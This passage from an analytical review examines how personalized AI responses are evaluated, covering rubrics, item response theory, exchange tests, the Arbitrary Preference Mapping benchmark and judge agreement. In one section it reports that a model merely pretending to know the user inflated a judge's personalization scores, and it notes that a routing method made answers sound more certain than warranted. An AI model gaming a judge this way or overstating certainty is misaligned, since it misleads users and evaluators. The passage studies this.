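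Gaasterland and colleagues conclude that there is too little good evidence to say whether the method is valid. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers* (Budgett, Sommerlad and colleagues, 2023), a later review of dementia research, found only one randomized trial that checked agreement between raters, and that trial used a different goal-setting method. A score of zero meant the expected outcome or the achievement of the goal in eight studies, and the patient's condition at the start in seven.

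In *Goal Attainment Scaling in Rehabilitation* (2023), Bard-Pondarré, Villepinte and colleagues call the method a heterogeneous group of methodologies. They warn that converting loose ratings into T-scores wrongly suggests a standardized scale with equal steps. Moving from −1 to 0 may take a patient far more progress than moving from 0 to +1, but both count as one point in the formula. *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* (2023) lists unequal steps among the main criticisms of the method, along with goals that are too easy or too hard.

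Gaasterland and colleagues say one possible improvement is to let patients choose from a bank of goals whose properties researchers already know. They doubt this would work for rare diseases, where patients are few and their goals vary widely. It would also require a way to measure how difficult each goal is.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions, estimates difficulty and ability together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty, as Tennant and Küçükdeveci (2023) explain for rehabilitation. The two-parameter model adds discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Applied to rubrics, responses are the test-takers and criteria are the items. The probability that a response of quality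 $\theta$ meets a criterion with difficulty $b$ and discrimination $a$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A response whose quality equals a criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. With $a = 1$, a response of quality 1 has an 88% chance of meeting a criterion of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance of meeting one of difficulty 3. It would therefore score about 0.88 on a rubric containing only the easier criteria and about 0.12 on one containing only the harder criteria. An evaluator who knew the difficulties could infer the same quality from either score.

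An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone how difficult one prompt's criteria are compared with another's. Suppose two prompts have no criteria in common. If the evaluator adds 1 to the quality of every response to the second prompt and 1 to the difficulty of each of its criteria, every probability stays the same. The data fit equally well whether the second prompt has better responses and harder criteria or worse responses and easier ones, so comparing the prompts requires something that links their scales.

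An evaluator could link scores on two prompts with different rubrics by having the same models answer both and treating each model, not each response, as a test-taker. This assumes that each model's ability is the same on both prompts, so the evaluator cannot tell whether models are better at one than the other. Criteria shared by both rubrics could also link the scores.

### A common scale from shared criteria

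*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses shared criteria to evaluate search results. A judge model first compares the documents for one query in groups of ten, which gives a detailed ranking. But the scores have no common zero or unit across queries, so the best of a poor set of documents can score as high as the best of a good set.

The judge then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, whatever the query. The easiest question, with a difficulty of −2.57, is whether the document's topic is clearly related to the query. The hardest, at 4.12, is whether the document treats the topic in depth. With the discriminations that Schmidt and colleagues estimated, a document of quality 0 has about a 95% chance of passing the easiest question and a 6% chance of passing the hardest.

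These answers determine how to shift and stretch each query's scores:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \tau \times \text{original score} + \alpha$$

If most of a query's documents fail even the easy questions, $\alpha$ lowers all of that query's scores. The stretch $\tau$ corrects for differences between queries in the size of a point. Across the middle 90% of queries, $\tau$ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, so a one-point gap on one query could be equivalent to a three-point gap on another.

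To test the method, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation across queries between the average score of a query's documents and their average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. Calibration doesn't change the order of documents within a query, so this improvement came entirely from putting the queries on a common scale. Some of the agreement may be because the people answered questions similar to the judge's five. Neither the scores nor the grades measured whether the documents were factually correct.

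Individualized rubrics usually lack shared criteria that could link their scores. More than a quarter of HealthBench's conversations include none of its recurring consensus criteria. An evaluator could add a few general criteria to every rubric as anchors, but these would need to be equally demanding on every prompt, which is hard to arrange. "Answers the question directly" is easy to meet if the user asks for the capital of France and much harder if the user asks whether to change careers. A common scale based on these anchors would also measure general quality, so the user's own criteria would fit on it only if they measured general quality too.

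### Estimating difficulty from a criterion's text

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply item response theory to rubrics with no shared criteria. They use rubrics to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from their relative scores. The usual score is the share of available points. Yazdani and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion. They then calculate the quality that best explains a response's verdicts on all the criteria. Two responses with equal points can get different quality estimates, for example if one met the criteria that best separate good responses from poor ones.

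The benefit for training varied by model. Across four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria after training with this method than after training with points. Qwen3.5-2B met 0.2 percentage points fewer, and Llama 3.1 8B met 0.1 percentage points more. Yazdani and colleagues trained each model once per method, so chance could account for some of the difference.

The method did halve the number of verdicts by choosing the most informative criteria for the judge to check, and Qwen3.5-4B still performed about as well as it did with points and full judging.

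None of this puts different prompts on a common scale. Yazdani and colleagues describe the quality they estimate as specific to the rubric. That is enough for training, because the method compares eight responses to the same prompt. Comparing prompts would require accurate difficulties, and a criterion's text predicts its difficulty only roughly. The rank correlation between predicted difficulty and that observed in responses was 0.38 to 0.48. If the network underestimated the difficulty of a whole rubric, every response to that prompt would look worse than it was.

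### Do the criteria measure one quality?

Both methods assume that all the criteria measure a single quality, and that a better response is more likely to meet each of them. If this is true, then among responses of equal quality, those that meet one criterion are no more or less likely to meet another. For the five search questions, Schmidt and colleagues found that the average correlation between answers fell from 0.60 to 0.12 once they accounted for quality, so the assumption is reasonable for those questions.

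The evidence is more mixed for prompt-specific rubrics. Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Much of the rest came from criteria with similar wording, which suggests partial duplicates more than a second quality. But when their model predicted a response's verdict on one criterion from its other verdicts, the AUROC was only 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. A plain average of the other verdicts predicted as well as the model. Verdicts may be hard to predict because the criteria measure different things, or because a short rubric gives only a noisy estimate of quality.

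A user's own criteria are especially likely to break the assumption, because people often want things that conflict. The student wants all the causes of the First World War in under 30 words, and no single quality makes a response more likely to meet both criteria. Different users' criteria can also conflict, as those of the food-science student and the first-time baker do over technical terms.

Neither method would reveal such a conflict directly, because both require every discrimination to be positive. A criterion that better responses tend to fail would look uninformative, with a discrimination close to zero. An evaluator can check for conflicts by looking for pairs of criteria whose verdicts are negatively correlated across responses to the same prompt. Both papers suggest extending the model to include several qualities, which could allow for conflicts, but a single user's rubric may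 have too few criteria to estimate more than one quality.

Kiresuk and Sherman made a similar assumption about patients. They expected that a patient who succeeded on goals chosen by one clinician would have done about as well on goals chosen by another, though they called this an empirical question. Gaasterland and colleagues consider the lack of one clear construct a problem for validating the method, and suggest treating goal attainment as the construct, whatever the goals are. The equivalent for rubrics is to report only compliance. A company could then say that its model meets 80% of what one group of users asks for and 70% of what another group does, but not that the model's responses to the first group are better.

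### Ranking models separately for each user

An evaluator who wants to know which model suits a particular person can rank the models separately for each user and see how much the rankings differ. This doesn't require scores that are comparable between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses to their own prompt. There were no rubrics, so differences in rubric strictness could not affect the results.

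Of 13,383 users, 115 had voted at least 25 times. Gârbacea and colleagues produced a ranking of up to 20 models for each of these users and calculated its rank correlation with the ranking from all users. They did this with both Elo and Bradley–Terry, using the same votes. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts every model at the same rating and adjusts the ratings after each vote. Bradley–Terry finds the model strengths that best explain all the votes at once. The mean correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

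Sparse data could produce low correlations even if users mostly agreed. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so 25 votes cover at most 13% of them. The average user in the study submitted 59 different prompts, which comes to about six votes per model if they are spread evenly. A ranking based on so few votes is mostly noise, and noise lowers correlations by a known amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{user}} \times R_{\text{overall}}}$$

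Here $R$ is the reliability of each ranking, meaning the correlation expected between two rankings from separate, equally large sets of votes. Suppose a user's true preferences correlate at 0.8 with the overall ranking, which is perfectly reliable, and the user's own ranking has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √0.2, or about 0.36. The formula assumes ordinary correlations with independent errors, so it is only approximate for ranks.

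By the same formula, a true correlation of 0.8 would produce the Elo result of 0.43 if the reliability were about 0.29. It would produce the Bradley–Terry result of 0.04 only if the reliability were about 0.003, which would make the Bradley–Terry rankings almost pure noise. The rankings may be that noisy with so little data. If a model wins all of its few votes from a user, its estimated Bradley–Terry strength has no finite value, and its rank depends on how the software handles this. Elo limits the effect of any one vote to 32 points.

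Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that the gap arises because Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo smooths them toward the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings use only that user's votes, so smoothing pulls them toward the equal ratings that all models start with. That would not by itself create agreement with other people. The 95% interval for the Bradley–Terry mean, from −0.01 to 0.10, doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it reflects variation among the 115 users, and noise in each user's ranking would lower the whole interval.

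Some of the differences between users may still be real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' model ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo ratings and 12% less for Bradley–Terry ratings than assuming that everyone has average preferences. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the design of their networks using the same 18. Because people vote on answers to their own prompts, a personal ranking may also reflect what someone asks about as much as what they like in an answer.

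Splitting each user's votes into two random halves and comparing the resulting rankings would show how reliable the rankings are. If 59 votes give a reliability of 0.2, the standard formula for lengthening a test implies that reaching 0.8 would take 16 times as many, or about 940 votes from one person.

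## Separating a match to the user's criteria from general quality

A response can score well on a user's rubric even if the model had no information about that user. Most people want answers that are correct, clear and relevant, so their rubrics usually overlap a lot. A high compliance score therefore shows that the response met this user's criteria, but not that the model adapted to the user.

*PREF* (Fu, Rahmani et al., 2025) assumes that a single exhaustive answer would satisfy everyone if people had unlimited attention. Personalization matters because attention is limited. But a rubric that only lists what an answer should include ignores that limit. A long generic answer could cover what two very different users asked for and lose no points on either user's rubric for the parts that user didn't need, unless the rubric had a criterion for length.

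Some rubrics give generic answers almost no credit. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes a pilot rubric for one user, on which reports written without any information about that user scored 0.07 and reports written with the user's dialogue scored between 0.86 and 0.95. Other rubrics may not be this specific, so an evaluator has to check.

### The exchange test

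Suppose users A and B send the same prompt, and a model writes one response for each of them. In the exchange test, the evaluator scores both responses on both rubrics:

| | A's rubric | B's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Response written for A | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Response written for B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The response written for user A leads by 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 on A's rubric, and the response written for user B leads by 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 on B's rubric. The contrast is the sum of these two leads, 0.15. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* gives the same formula divided by two, which would make the contrast 0.075 per user, but the project never built the test.

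The contrast removes general quality and leniency if their effects on the score simply add up. Let the score of response *y* on rubric *r* be

$$S_r(y) = \mu + \ell_r + q_y + m_{ry}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\ell_r$ is the leniency of the rubric, $q_y$ is the general quality of the response, and $m_{ry}$ is how well this response matches this rubric in particular. If $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the responses written for A and B, the two advantages are

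$$
\begin{aligned}
S_A(Y_A) - S_A(Y_B) &= (q_A - q_B) + (m_{AA} - m_{AB}) \\
S_B(Y_B) - S_B(Y_A) &= (q_B - q_A) + (m_{BB} - m_{BA})
\end{aligned}
$$

Leniency drops out of each line because both scores come from the same rubric. Quality drops out when the lines are added, because the difference in quality helps one response exactly as much as it hurts the other. Only the matches remain:

$$\text{contrast} = (m_{AA} + m_{BB}) - (m_{AB} + m_{BA})$$

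"Quality" here means anything that raises a response's score on both rubrics, including flattery or length if the judge gives higher scores for them.

An evaluator who scores only one response on both rubrics can't correct for one rubric being more lenient than the other. *PAG-Agent* (2026), which generates music albums to suit a user's taste, takes an album's fit with the intended user and subtracts its average fit with other users. This corrects for albums that appeal to everyone, but a user whose taste is easy to match will still get a higher score. In the table, the response written for A scores 0.25 higher on A's rubric than on B's, while the response written for B scores 0.10 lower on B's rubric than on A's. A's rubric gives scores that are 0.175 higher on average, and after correcting for that, each response has an advantage of 0.075 on the rubric it was written for. Without the correction,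 the model would seem to have adapted to A but not to B.

If the model sends both users the same response, the contrast is zero however good the response is. Zero correctly indicates that the model didn't adapt, but the contrast doesn't measure how well the model serves people. A generic response that scored 0.85 on both rubrics would score higher than both responses in the table, so evaluators should report own-rubric scores next to the contrast.

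### When the contrast misleads

The cancellation fails if quality counts for more on one rubric than on the other. Suppose neither response is tailored to anyone, but the one sent to A meets 90% of a set of ordinary criteria and the one sent to B meets 50%. A's rubric consists of those criteria, so the responses score 0.90 and 0.50 on it. Half of B's rubric, by weight, is so easy that both responses meet it, and the other half consists of the same ordinary criteria, so they score 0.95 and 0.75 on that rubric. The contrast is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, higher than in the first example, even though the model did not adapt to either user.

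If the better response had gone to B, the contrast would have been −0.20. Over many pairs of users, such errors average out as long as response quality is unrelated to how easy the user's rubric is. But people who describe their needs in detail may get better responses and also write more demanding rubrics, which would push the average contrast up.

The result also depends on who the second user is. If A and B want the same things, the contrast will be near zero even if the model identified both users' preferences perfectly. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reduces the influence of any one pairing by swapping in five randomly chosen users and averaging the results.

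In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of partner matters in a simpler kind of swap. Their model sorted news articles into categories using other articles from the same user's history. Replacing that history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, while replacing it with a similar user's lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The loss was 0.9 points with an artificial history assembled from other people's articles to match the original's categories and content. Most of the 10.1-point loss therefore came from the change of topic rather than the change of user.

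They also trained a model without any history. The user's own history improved on that model by only 2.3 points, while a random user's history was 7.9 points worse. The large gap therefore came mainly from the harm done by the wrong history.

The exchange test has the same weakness, because a response written for B may do badly on A's rubric just because it keeps mentioning B's hobbies. Suppose a generic response to the prompt in the first example would have scored 0.80 on A's rubric and 0.60 on B's. The contrast of 0.15 would still show that the model told the two users apart, but neither would have gained anything from this. Scoring a generic response on both rubrics is an easy way to check whether they did.

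A contrast from a single pair is also noisy. If each of the four scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the contrast's error has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a contrast of 0.15 from one pair would be weak evidence.

Another option is to keep the responses fixed and change what the judge sees. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared responses that assistants wrote with and without a short profile of the user. When the judge saw no profile, it preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when it saw the user's true profile. With a scrambled profile, the shift was 57% smaller. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user, but 43% of it remained even with the wrong profile. Some of that may be real matching, since the profiles list only seven coarse traits,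 such as age group and region, and a scrambled one will often be partly right.

None of these swaps can detect an assumption that the response and the rubric share. If the model and the rubric author both assume that a user prefers plain words because the user is 70, the response gets credit for a match even if this user has no such preference.

### Arbitrary Preference Mapping

*Arbitrary Preference Mapping* (APM; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) makes such assumptions useless by assigning preferences at random. The benchmark has ten user traits, including enthusiastic, anxious and tech-savvy, and ten response styles, including persuasive, casual and gentle. In each run, it links every trait to a random style and randomly sets whether people with that trait like or dislike that style. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run and dislike gentle ones in the next.

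A language model rewrites ordinary prompts so that their wording reflects the user's trait. The system under test receives two of these prompts, but not the user's trait or the links, and then answers a new one. During training, however, it can query simulated users' ratings of any response, and so learn what users who write in a certain way tend to like.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the user has trait *i*, −1 if the user has the opposite trait, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_{ji}$ be the hidden link between trait *i* and style *j*, positive for a liking and negative for a dislike, and let $J_j(y)$ be the judge's rating of how strongly response *y* shows style *j*. The reward is

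$$r = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\, a_i\, J_j(y)$$

Suppose the user is enthusiastic, the style linked to enthusiasm is persuasiveness, and the judge rates a response 8 for persuasiveness. The reward is +8 if enthusiastic users like persuasive responses in this run and −8 if they dislike them. Both are equally likely, so a model that ignores the user gets 0 on average. If the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives the response a 10, the possible rewards become +10 and −10, and the average is still 0.

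The benchmark's main theorem generalizes this example. A model that doesn't use the user's history has an expected reward of zero under any judge, given two assumptions: each link averages zero over the random draws, and the links are independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the response. The proof takes one line. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and independence allows each term to be split in two:

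$$E[r] = \sum_{j,i} E[C_{ji}]\; E[a_i\, J_j(y)] = 0$$

The judge's biases affect only the second factor, and the first is zero. Spohn and colleagues also prove that if two such models compete, each wins half the time, counting ties as half a win. The proof assumes that every set of preferences is as likely as its exact opposite.

The guarantee holds on average over many draws of the links. In a single run, an unpersonalized model can score well by chance, so the reported results are averages over ten runs.

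The proof requires only that the model's response be independent of the links, so it also covers a model that reads the user's history but has had no feedback. Such a model could recognize every enthusiastic user and still score zero on average, because the history doesn't show what enthusiastic users want in this run. To score above zero, a system has to learn the links from other users' ratings and then recognize the trait in a new user.

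Training can also break the independence assumption. If most users shared a trait, a system could learn from their ratings which style was popular and use it for everyone, earning a positive reward without any personalization. Assigning each trait to as many users as its opposite would prevent this.

The best method they tested, routing, uses a small classifier to predict the user's preferred style and then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive". With Qwen-3.5-27B, the personalized response beat the unpersonalized one for 64% of users, excluding ties, a win-to-loss ratio of 1.79. When the researchers gave the model the correct style, the ratio rose to 2.88, or 74% of users. Retrieval methods, which show the model what similar training users liked, reached about 1.17. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, routing reached 1.40 and retrieval had no effect. Routing on Qwen improved with more history,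 from 1.52 with one earlier prompt to 2.21 with four.

But routing also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 0.81 to 0.71. Evaluators have to measure losses like this separately, because the benchmark's reward and exchange contrasts are both designed to exclude general quality.

### Points for pretending to know the user

Spohn and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge simply rates how personalized a response is. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts normally, then with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, and then with an instruction to be warm. It had no information about any user. A much smaller model answered the same prompts. The judge rated every response from 1 to 10, once without a profile and once against a randomly chosen persona that the model had never seen:

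| Responses | General quality | Personalization, no profile | Personalization, random persona | Balanced style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

Pretending to know the user raised the personalization rating from 1.90 to 8.89 while making the responses worse. When the judge had a persona to check against, the effect was smaller, but the rating still more than doubled. That comparison includes averages below 1, which is odd on a scale that starts at 1. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), model judges also rated personalization higher than people did.

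The larger model also scored higher than the smaller one on every personalization rating, though neither had any information about the users, so the judge's scores partly reflected general quality.

The last column simulates the random links. The judge rated each response on the ten styles, and a coin flip decided whether to keep each rating or replace it with 11 minus the rating. The coin flips bring all four averages close to the midpoint, 5.5, and would do so even if the judge gave ratings at random. The averages therefore show that pretending doesn't raise the score, but they don't show that the judge can recognize the styles.

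### What arbitrary preferences leave out

A real person who writes in technical jargon probably wants a technical answer, and a good assistant would act on that before getting any feedback. In Arbitrary Preference Mapping, such guesses don't raise the score on average, because the links between users' traits and their preferences are arbitrary. A system with a low score may therefore still serve real people well. A high score shows only that a system can learn such links from feedback, including ones that no real population has.

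In return, a system can't get credit for relying on a stereotype instead of information about the user. Benchmarks such as *PrefDisco* run a real risk of giving that credit, because a system can score well if its assumptions match those of the models that generated the users.

The simulated users also reveal their traits more plainly than most real people do when they ask a question. In the rewritten prompts, the phrase "nervous about" is more than 6,000 times as common among anxious users as among users with other traits. The benchmark may therefore make it too easy to recognize a trait and too hard to guess what follows from it, and it isn't clear which problem affects the final scores more.

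Some of the styles are more than a matter of taste. One is acknowledging uncertainty, and because the signs are random, some users want responses that avoid it. A system that gives them what they want will sometimes have to sound more certain than it should. This may be part of why routing did worse on TruthfulQA.

The exchange test can use real people's criteria, but a contrast of zero indicates no adaptation only if quality and leniency have additive effects on the score.

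### Pairs with similar general quality

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, try to hold general quality constant when generating the responses. Their benchmark tests reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models with the scores. It has 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes the asker's personal criteria for each question. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet those criteria and another to avoid meeting them. The reward model should score the first higher.

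People rated all the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The pairs were close in general quality, though Ma and colleagues describe them as equivalent. In every subject area, the preferred responses scored 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

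If the pairs differed only in ways that depend on the user, a reward model with no information about the user would be right half the time. The best one was right 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area. Gemini 3 Flash, given the personal criteria, was right 98% to 99% of the time. So general quality, or something else that doesn't depend on the user, is enough to achieve about half of Gemini's improvement over chance.

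Ma and colleagues attribute this to personal criteria that are also good general advice. For example, one user with a problem at work wants help communicating with a supervisor, and a model can guess that a good answer should include this. They also argue that models can't rely on writing style instead, because classifiers that saw only features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words never exceeded 65%. But all of them exceeded 61%, so the preferred and rejected responses differ somewhat in style.

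A reward model's accuracy on this benchmark is therefore best compared with its accuracy without user information, not with 50%. Adding users' past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but when another model first turned those questions into criteria, they were often more accurate than without user information.

In an exchange design, two users ask the same question and each prefers a different one of two responses. A judge that ignores the user will choose the same response both times and be right exactly once, which fixes the baseline at 50% even if one response is much better written. The design requires users who share a question but have different needs, whereas this benchmark has one question per user.

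### Is a user's own writing a guide to what they want?

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the user's own writing as the standard. Their method, PARL, trains a model to write a rubric from a person's past product reviews, Reddit posts or news headlines, and keeps only criteria that those texts consistently meet. Training then rewards rubrics that score the person's next text higher than versions of it written by language models.

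A variant trained only to write rubrics that the user's own text would satisfy shows why the comparison with model-written text is necessary. On product reviews, every user's text met all the criteria in its rubric, but so did at least 99.8% of the texts from each of the seven model-based methods tested. The rubrics therefore contained almost no information about the user.

With the comparison included, the rubrics became more selective. These are the shares of texts that met every criterion for one version of the method:

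| Task | User's own text | Best model imitation | Models without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 22.5% to 33.0% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 19.6% to 29.6% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 25.3% to 46.8% |

The rubrics easily distinguish users' writing from the output of models without extra training, but barely distinguish it from the output of models trained to imitate it. The imitations may be very good, or the rubrics may miss what is individual about each writer. A rubric could also do well by describing how people in general write reviews, because all the texts it should score lower come from models. An exchange test with human-written responses, in which each user's text is scored on another user's rubric, would check for this.

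Even a rubric that identified the writer perfectly might not describe what that person wants from a model. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) assumes that people's preferences explain how they write. That assumption is most plausible when the model writes on the user's behalf. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), matching suggestions to a writer's style made people feel more ownership of the result and use about 5 percentage points more of the AI's text. But even then, people don't always want text that sounds like them. Participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) generally preferred workplace messages that did, but one called a tailored message "the wrong personal", and for some tasks, such as handling a last-minute schedule change, generic wording seemed sufficient and safer.

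A user's own writing is a much weaker guide to what they want when they are going to read the response. People who type short, careless questions don't usually want answers written the same way. The first-time baker asks about rising dough because they can't write the most helpful explanation themselves. People also write less well than they would like. Someone might prefer a model's tidier version of their own review, but PARL's training treats the original as better by definition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only users can define their own preferences and call their method a proxy.

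Researchers could test the proxy by showing people their own text and a model's version without saying which is which, asking which they would rather use, and checking whether the rubric predicts the choice. For questions and answers, they would have to skip the writing samples and ask people to choose between responses.

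## How often judges agree that a written criterion is met

Even a good rubric gives useful scores only if judges apply it consistently. To test this, researchers give two judges the same responses and criteria and count how often they agree. In the evaluations below, kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, ranges from less than 0.4 to almost 0.9.

### Agreement in five evaluations

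*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. The professionals who wrote the rubrics had to make each criterion cover a single point, include everything a judge would need to know, and be clear enough that most readers would judge it the same way. For 101 of the questions, two experts separately judged responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The average kappa between a model judge and the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

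By this measure, two of the models agree with an expert slightly more than another expert does. Macro F1 reverses the order, at 0.813 for the two experts and 0.802 for GPT-4.1. This is odd, because the two statistics are closely related. For any two judges' verdicts on the same items,

$$\kappa \ge 2 \times \text{macro F1} - 1$$

Kappa for two judges is at least twice their macro F1 minus one. The two values are equal when both judges say "met" equally often, and usually close when they don't. The figures for the three models fit this rule, but the experts' reported kappa is below 0.626, the minimum implied by their macro F1 of 0.813. Unless Akyürek and colleagues calculated the experts' kappa and macro F1 from different sets of verdicts, one of these figures must be wrong. If the kappa is wrong, the experts agree with each other slightly more than any of the models agrees with them.

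The same rule gives an approximate kappa for evaluations that report only macro F1, such as HealthBench. The macro F1 between GPT-4.1 and physicians was 0.709, which implies a kappa of about 0.42. But this check covered only the 34 recurring consensus criteria, so it doesn't directly show how well anyone judges the many thousands of other criteria, each of which physicians wrote for a single conversation.

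*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, each with its own rubric, to Japanese medicine, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers with 119. Two physicians separately judged one response to each conversation. Both physicians saw the same wording for 911 of the criteria, and they agreed on 75.6% of those verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. The physicians were also reviewing the rubrics for mistakes at the time, so each may sometimes have judged a criterion as they thought it should read.

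*ClinConsensus* has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of its cases. Two separate groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior doctors, judged the same responses from 11 models to 250 cases. Across 82,500 pairs of verdicts, macro F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model wrote the responses.

*iPrefBench*, the benchmark for phone agents, reports the highest agreement. On 100 recorded runs, Claude Sonnet 5 and a human annotator agreed on 95.7% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.89. Two annotators each graded 50 different runs, so there is no figure for agreement between humans to compare this with.

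| Evaluation | Judges compared | Macro F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Two experts | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| *PRBench* | GPT-4.1 and an expert | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 and physicians | 0.709 | about 0.42 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Two physicians | 0.756 | 0.51 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Two physicians | 0.71 to 0.84 | about 0.41 to 0.67 |
| *iPrefBench* | Claude Sonnet 5 and an annotator | not reported | 0.89 |

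### Why some verdicts are easier than others

The criteria in *iPrefBench* leave little room for interpretation. One might require the agent to reserve a table, and another might require the reservation to be for four people at 7:30. The judge sees screenshots of every step and knows which values the user intended.

Criteria that depended on the user were no harder to judge than the rest. When a second model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged all the runs, its kappa with Claude was 0.92 on personalization criteria and 0.87 on action-completion criteria. An evaluator who can write a preference as an exact value can therefore expect consistent verdicts, though the user might still disagree with them.

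Many criteria for written responses are matters of degree, such as whether a warning is strong enough. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Satya Borgohain and Roy Mariathas tested whether such wording causes disagreement. They had three models classify the statements in HealthBench's consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Physicians split more often on criteria with a larger share of normative statements. But that share, the criterion's word count and the response's length together explained only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians split. The test could have missed a stronger effect because it compared only 34 criteria, and 70% of their statements were normative.

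Agreement also depends on the response. In *ClinConsensus*, it was lowest for responses from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of these two models, macro F1 fell below 0.6 on about 28% of cases, compared with about 6% for the three models with the highest agreement. Where physicians disagreed most, the responses were often plausible overall but left a required point implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency. One physician may give credit for an implied point, while another may want it stated.

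Part of that gap may come from how many physicians judged each model. The second group had 21 to 31 physicians for each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 for each of the other seven. With so few, one unusually strict physician could affect a model's result much more.

Missing information in the prompt has a clearer effect on whether judges agree. HealthBench's physicians tagged some prompts as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, and others as uncertain only because the medicine is unsettled. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing or ambiguous information, 13.4% of those with only medical uncertainty and 13.2% of those with neither. If a user asks about a dose without mentioning age or kidney disease, two physicians may picture different patients and judge the same advice differently.

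Borgohain and Mariathas emphasize that these tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But each case has only two physicians, who either split or match, and that outcome is largely unpredictable even when the odds are known. Suppose physicians had a 5% chance of splitting on half the cases and a 40% chance on the other half. Knowing which half each case belonged to would explain only 18% of the variation. Tags that explain a small percentage of the variation can therefore still mark differences that matter, such as a split rate twice as high.

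### What 60,896 physician verdicts show

Borgohain and Mariathas also break down the variance in the verdicts by source. Their data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as disagreement over particular cases and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

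The 81.8% remainder does not support that interpretation, because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If some responses meet a criterion and others don't, that variation goes into the remainder even when every physician agrees on which responses meet it. If all 186 physicians had agreed on every case, the physician component would be zero, but the criterion component could still be 15.8%, and the remainder would then be 84.2%.

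The split rate gives a better estimate. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. Their agreement corrected for chance is therefore roughly

$$1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} \approx 0.36$$

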